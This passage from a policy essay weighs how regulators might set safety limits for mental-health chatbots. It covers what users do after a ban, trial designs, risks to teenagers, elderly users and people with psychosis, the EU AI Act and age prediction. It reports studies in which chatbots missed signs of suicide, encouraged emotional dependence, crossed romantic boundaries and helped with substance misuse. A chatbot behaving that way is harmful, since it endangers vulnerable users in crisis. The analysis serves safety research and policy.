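People who lose access to a chatbot often cannot get professional care quickly. *Beyond Simulations* cites research in which fewer than 20% of American psychiatrists could see new patients and median waits for psychiatric services were 43 to 67 days. Many users already have a therapist, however. Insel cites a survey in which nearly half of people with a self-reported mental disorder had turned to a chatbot, and observes that many patients now combine seeing a therapist with using a chatbot. These users would lose support between sessions but keep their main source of care.

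There is less evidence about friends and family. Most of the young Americans who sought mental-health advice from a chatbot had told nobody about it, which could mean that they had no one to tell or that the chatbot made telling someone seem unnecessary. Laura Reiley believes the latter happened to her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg. In the Replika survey, more students said the chatbot had encouraged contact with people than said it had replaced such contact. Insel reports that 92.7% of young users in RAND's earlier survey found a chatbot's advice at least somewhat helpful, but that does not show whether a friend's advice would have helped more.

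The effect of a ban can depend heavily on what users turn to instead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 at-risk users each have a 2% chance of serious harm, from any cause, in a year while using a chatbot. A regulator bans it, and they turn to the alternatives in the table.

| What they do instead | Share of users | Chance of serious harm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| See a professional | 10% | 1% |
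| Confide in a friend or relative | 20% | 1.5% |
| Use another chatbot | 50% | 2.2% |
| Nothing | 20% | 2.5% |

With the chatbot, 200 people come to serious harm. Without it, the four groups contribute 10, 30, 110 and 50 cases, also 200 in total, so the ban doesn't change the overall number. If 500 of the people who would do nothing saw a professional instead, the ban would prevent seven or eight cases a year. It would cause as many if 500 of the people who would see a professional did nothing instead. Supporters and opponents of the ban could therefore agree on the chatbot's failure rate and on how bad each failure is, and still disagree about the ban because they expect people to do different things without the chatbot.

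### Evidence that would settle it

AI companies could measure the harm from false alarms by randomly assigning users to one of two alarm settings, both of which clinicians considered acceptable. They could then compare how many people used the crisis link, left the conversation or wrote less openly in the following weeks. An ethics committee would have to approve the experiment, and users would have to consent. The results would show whether the more sensitive setting identifies more people in danger or mainly leads them to hide it.

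Measuring a chatbot's benefits requires a better comparison than a waitlist. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to a group that only filled in questionnaires. The comparison with ChatGPT is especially useful for policy because many people would switch to a general assistant if they lost a specialised product. But with about 62 people in each group, such a trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and smaller differences would matter across millions of users.

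A trial that measured suicide attempts would have to be much larger. If 2% of users at risk attempt suicide in a year and a chatbot reduces this to 1.5%, researchers would need about 22,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a huge number for a university, but it is small compared with the estimated 1.8 million people with signs of suicidal planning who use OpenAI's chatbot every week. Researchers could not ethically deny all support to suicidal people, so they would have to compare the chatbot with something like a scripted app plus an offer of human contact.

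Researchers could also find out by studying New York's limits on chatbots for minors, which take effect in January 2027. They could compare New York with neighbouring states on which chatbots teenagers use and on changes in hospital visits for self-harm and calls to 988. They would also need to survey teenagers before and after the limits take effect, because hospital records cannot show whether those who stopped using a chatbot talked to a parent, found another app or kept their thoughts to themselves. The first survey has to take place within the next few weeks.

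## Whether the most vulnerable users need their own limits

A regulator that limits the harm from a chatbot has to decide whether the limit applies on average or to each group of users. About 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, a chatbot with a million users would have 1,500 at risk. If the regulator allows the chatbot to add 1 in a million to the average user's yearly risk of death, it permits one death a year. If failures kill only users at risk, each of them faces an added risk of 1 in 1,500, which is about 670 times the stated limit and nearly seven times the level that HSE considers unacceptable for the public.

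If a share *p* of users bears all the harm, a limit of *L* on the average risk lets each of them face a risk of *L*/*p*.

An average failure rate can hide differences between groups even when it counts only users at risk. If a chatbot fails in 0.5% of risky exchanges with adults and 5.5% of those with teenagers, and a tenth of the exchanges are with teenagers, its average failure rate is 1%. It would meet a 1% limit even though its failure rate with teenagers is 11 times its rate with adults.

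Limiting only the average failure rate across all users can prevent more harm than setting a separate limit for vulnerable users. A developer with a fixed budget might be able to prevent either ten serious harms among adults or two among teenagers, and a separate limit for teenagers could force it to prevent the two. Preventing the ten is easier to defend if the people left at higher risk knowingly accepted that risk, but it is doubtful that a 14-year-old has done so.

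### How much performance varies

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) compared many groups at once in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. They collected 18 reported cases of severe harm linked to chatbots and had GPT-5 turn them into 2,160 scenarios with people of different ages, sexes and incomes. Four models replied to the simulated users in conversations totaling 157,054 turns, and an LLM judge graded whether each reply made further harm more or less likely.

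Among non-neutral replies, the odds that a reply helped were 23.5% lower for elderly personas than for other adults. At the study's overall rate, that roughly means helping 52% of the time instead of 59%. Children had 14.4% higher odds of a helpful reply than adults, and teenagers 7.3% higher. GPT-5 wrote different stories for each group and may have given the elderly personas harder problems, which weakens the elderly result. The analysis also apparently treated replies in the same conversation as independent, which exaggerates its precision.

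The choice of model mattered far more than the user's age. GPT-5's replies helped 86.7% of the time on average, compared with 25.8% for Euryale, a model popular for companionship and role play. The researchers calculated that demographics accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in outcomes. So a regulator could probably protect elderly people better by keeping the worst models off the market than by closing the gap between age groups.

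Differences between conditions were larger. With neutral replies again excluded, 76.7% of the remaining replies helped in the depression scenarios and 65.9% in those about suicide, but only 50.4% in psychosis and 45.3% in addiction. A single limit for mental health could let good results on depression offset bad ones on psychosis. But simulated patients are weak evidence for such comparisons. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), the SIM-VAIL paper, cautions that its simulated users only approximate clinical presentations and cannot show whether chatbots treat men and women differently.

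Safety can also depend on the user's language. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested models on questions typical of children aged 7 to 11 and found that safety varied across languages and countries. For some groups, the relevant tests may not exist. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) reports that Arabic safety benchmarks check only for text a model should not produce, and none tests whether the model notices when a child writing in dialect discloses abuse.

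### What knowing the user's age changes

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. In about half, the chatbot was told that the user was 13 to 17 and instructed to prioritise safety and avoid encouraging dependence. The failure rate was 24.9% with these instructions and 43.3% without them. These rates are the share of each scenario's applicable safety criteria that the chatbots failed. A chatbot failed a criterion if it did so in any version of the scenario, so the failure rate per conversation would be lower.

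| Failure | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Not responding properly to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Not responding properly to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The instructions mostly reduced behaviour they explicitly discouraged, and did not help chatbots recognise hints of risk. Some models save the reasoning they produce before replying, and in 30% of opening turns where the teenager had revealed a warning sign, that reasoning mentioned the detail without treating it as a risk. Missing a hint is just as dangerous when the user is 40, so a special standard for teenagers may do least to prevent the failures most similar to those that affect adults. However, the study had no adult comparison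 group, and no teenagers checked whether the simulated ones were realistic.

The instructions gave the user's age and safety advice together, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Arif and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of age. Safety scores rose by 8.6% to 46.8% when the wording of a message suggested a child, and by another 9.9% to 30.4% when the model was told the user's age. Models therefore adapt somewhat to a child's way of writing, but they respond more safely when they are also told the age.

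### Risk that builds over weeks

People can also become vulnerable while using a chatbot. Morrin and colleagues describe users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and they want tests to include people who show no vulnerability at the start. A limit that applies only to users classed as vulnerable at sign-up would not cover these users.

Heavy users also face more risk from the same failure rate. If a chatbot fails in 0.1% of risky exchanges, independently each time, someone who has five such exchanges has a 0.5% chance of at least one failure, while someone who has 500 has a 39% chance. The gap grows if the chatbot fails more often as a conversation gets longer. Microsoft found in 2023 that its Bing chatbot was more likely to stray from the intended tone in long conversations, and it temporarily limited their length.

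Newer models may decline less over long conversations. Morrin and colleagues describe an OpenAI test of conversations with up to 40 turns, in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation went on, while the October version was more stable. But 40 turns is short compared with the hundreds of exchanges in some harmful spirals. Morrin and colleagues suggest measuring how many turns pass before the first high-risk sign appears, and checking short tests against much longer conversations. A regulator could also limit the chance that a heavy user experiences a failure within a month, which would protect people whom a limit per exchange does not.

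### Stricter protection in research and EU law

Medical research has long had stricter rules for children. In the United States, *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017) sets conditions that depend on the risk and on who benefits.

| Risk to the child | When the rules allow the study |
|---|---|
| Minimal | With a parent's permission and, where the child is capable of it, the child's agreement |
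| Greater, but the child may benefit directly | The benefit to the children justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as with the alternatives |
| Greater, with no direct benefit | The risk is only "a minor increase over minimal risk" and the study should yield vital knowledge about the child's condition |
| Anything else | The health secretary approves it after consulting experts and the public |

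The two middle categories also require permission and agreement. HHS, the US health department, compares minimal risk with the discomforts of a routine physical or psychological examination. eCFR's *Research involving greater than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit* shows that the rule on minor increases in risk was still in force in June 2026.

Applied to chatbots, these rules would stop a company from using adults' convenience to justify a serious risk to children. They would still allow a risky therapy chatbot that was likely to help the child using it, if no alternative offered a better balance of benefit and risk. FDA's advisers took a similar approach when they asked for stronger evidence for young patients. But the rules cover only research that the department conducts or supports, so a company could launch a chatbot commercially to millions of teenagers without meeting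 the requirements that would apply to a small federally funded trial.

Because involving parents can be dangerous, the rules also let an ethics committee waive parental permission, for example for neglected or abused children, if it substitutes another protection. A chatbot that alerts parents needs a similar exception, because the parent may be the reason the child is in distress. Strict protection also has drawbacks. For decades, researchers tested few medicines on children, so doctors had to guess at doses.

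Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so regulators don't need to prove that the company intended it. *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* quotes the provision and criticises it as unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the goal is to protect people's ability to make their own decisions.

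This ban might apply to a companion chatbot that uses a teenager's loneliness to keep them talking all night. It would rarely apply when a chatbot misses a hint that someone is suicidal, because overlooking a person isn't exploiting them. It may also not cover an adult in a first crisis who has no disability and is in no special social or economic situation.

Article 9, which covers only high-risk systems, requires something more like a safety limit, but lets a company choose its own test thresholds. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9*, the company must consider under-18s, and other vulnerable groups only "as appropriate". The article does not explicitly require a separate threshold for each group, so a company could consider teenagers carefully and still choose a threshold based on the average across all users.

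Galli and Novelli object that the Act mostly treats vulnerability as a trait of certain people. They argue that everyone who interacts with AI is vulnerable to some degree, depending on the system's design, and that the phrase "specific social situation" in Article 5 could cover this kind of vulnerability. Their argument fits what Morrin and colleagues report about users who deteriorate over time. It is also a reason to protect everyone rather than sort users into groups.

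### Working out who is vulnerable

To apply separate limits in live use, a company must identify the users those limits protect. Age is probably the easiest trait to identify. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active and the age the user stated. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the model may also use general topics of conversation. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the safer version. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company now publishes separate test results for under-18s, so it already applies a kind of group standard.

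The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's age-prediction system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 a week, that would put 12 million of them in the adult version. If the teen version failed in 1% of risky exchanges and the adult version in 5%, the failure rate for all minors would be about 1.5%, but a company that tested only accounts it had labelled as teenagers' would report 1%. The misclassified 12% would experience about 40% of the failures.

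The system can also mistake adults for teenagers. If it misclassified 1% of roughly a billion adults, ten million would lose features until they proved their age. They can do so through Persona, an outside company that asks for a selfie or an identity document and deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. This limits the loss of privacy, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults stuck in teen mode still find the check invasive.

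Speech seems to be an even less reliable guide to age. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and Casal (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to three AI models, which classified the children as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. Every model sometimes placed the same recording both under 13 and over 18. In one case, the software that passed recordings to a model silently encoded them twice, and the model classified young children as being in their thirties and forties. Stewart and colleagues conclude that companies should test the whole system, because testing the model alone would miss such a fault.

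Illness is harder to identify than age. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even a detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity would be right about only one in 15 of the people it flagged. Giving the wrongly flagged people a more cautious chatbot would do much less harm than sending them the police, but the company would hold guesses about the mental health of millions of people, and most of those guesses would be wrong. Self-report avoids this, and it could work well for someone recovering from an eating disorder who wants no diet advice. It would be much less useful for a manic person who feels wonderful or a 13-year-old who wants the adult version.

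Even when a company knows a user's age, it can miss signs of danger. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media in which an adult posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent. The testers received no parental alerts, even after conversations of up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. These conversations are too few to estimate a failure rate.

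Commentators disagree about whether governments should require age checks. Koh (2026), in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*, considers them essential. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media rules and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This dispute matters less if every user gets the same protection.

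### One strict limit for everyone

The alternative is to hold the whole system to the limit for the most vulnerable group. Nobody then has to show identification or let a company guess their diagnosis. This also protects teenagers whom the software mistakes for adults, and adults who become ill months after they start using the chatbot. California's Adam's Law already allows this, since a company that does not determine users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children.

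Supporters of separate limits answer that adults would lose too much if the strictest limits applied to everyone. A ban on romantic role play may be sensible for a 14-year-old but patronising for a 40-year-old. Mock and colleagues count some individual advice about medication as a failure, yet an adult who has missed a dose may need such advice. There is also not always a single strictest setting, because different groups can need opposite things. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may get worse with repeated reassurance, while a frightened person in a crisis may need it.

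These objections are strong against restrictions on content but weak against a strict limit on missed signs of a crisis. No adult benefits when a chatbot overlooks a hint that they are suicidal, although a more sensitive chatbot may bother more people with false alarms. It seems reasonable to hold every version of a chatbot to the same strict limit on misses and to vary the rules on romance, violence or dieting by age. A teenager mistaken for an adult could then see unsuitable content, but the chatbot would be no worse at recognising a crisis.

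A regulator can also check each group's failure rate without identifying any real users, by testing the chatbot on simulated teenagers, elderly people or patients with psychosis. Testing each group separately requires more trials and is more likely to reject a good product. If the limit is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.05% in each of five groups, the chatbot has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of completing 3,000 trials per group without a failure. Allowing three failures in 7,750 trials per group would be fairer. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.01% would then pass in all five groups about 96% of the time, but one at 0.05% would still usually fail in at least one, so developers would have to aim well below the limit.
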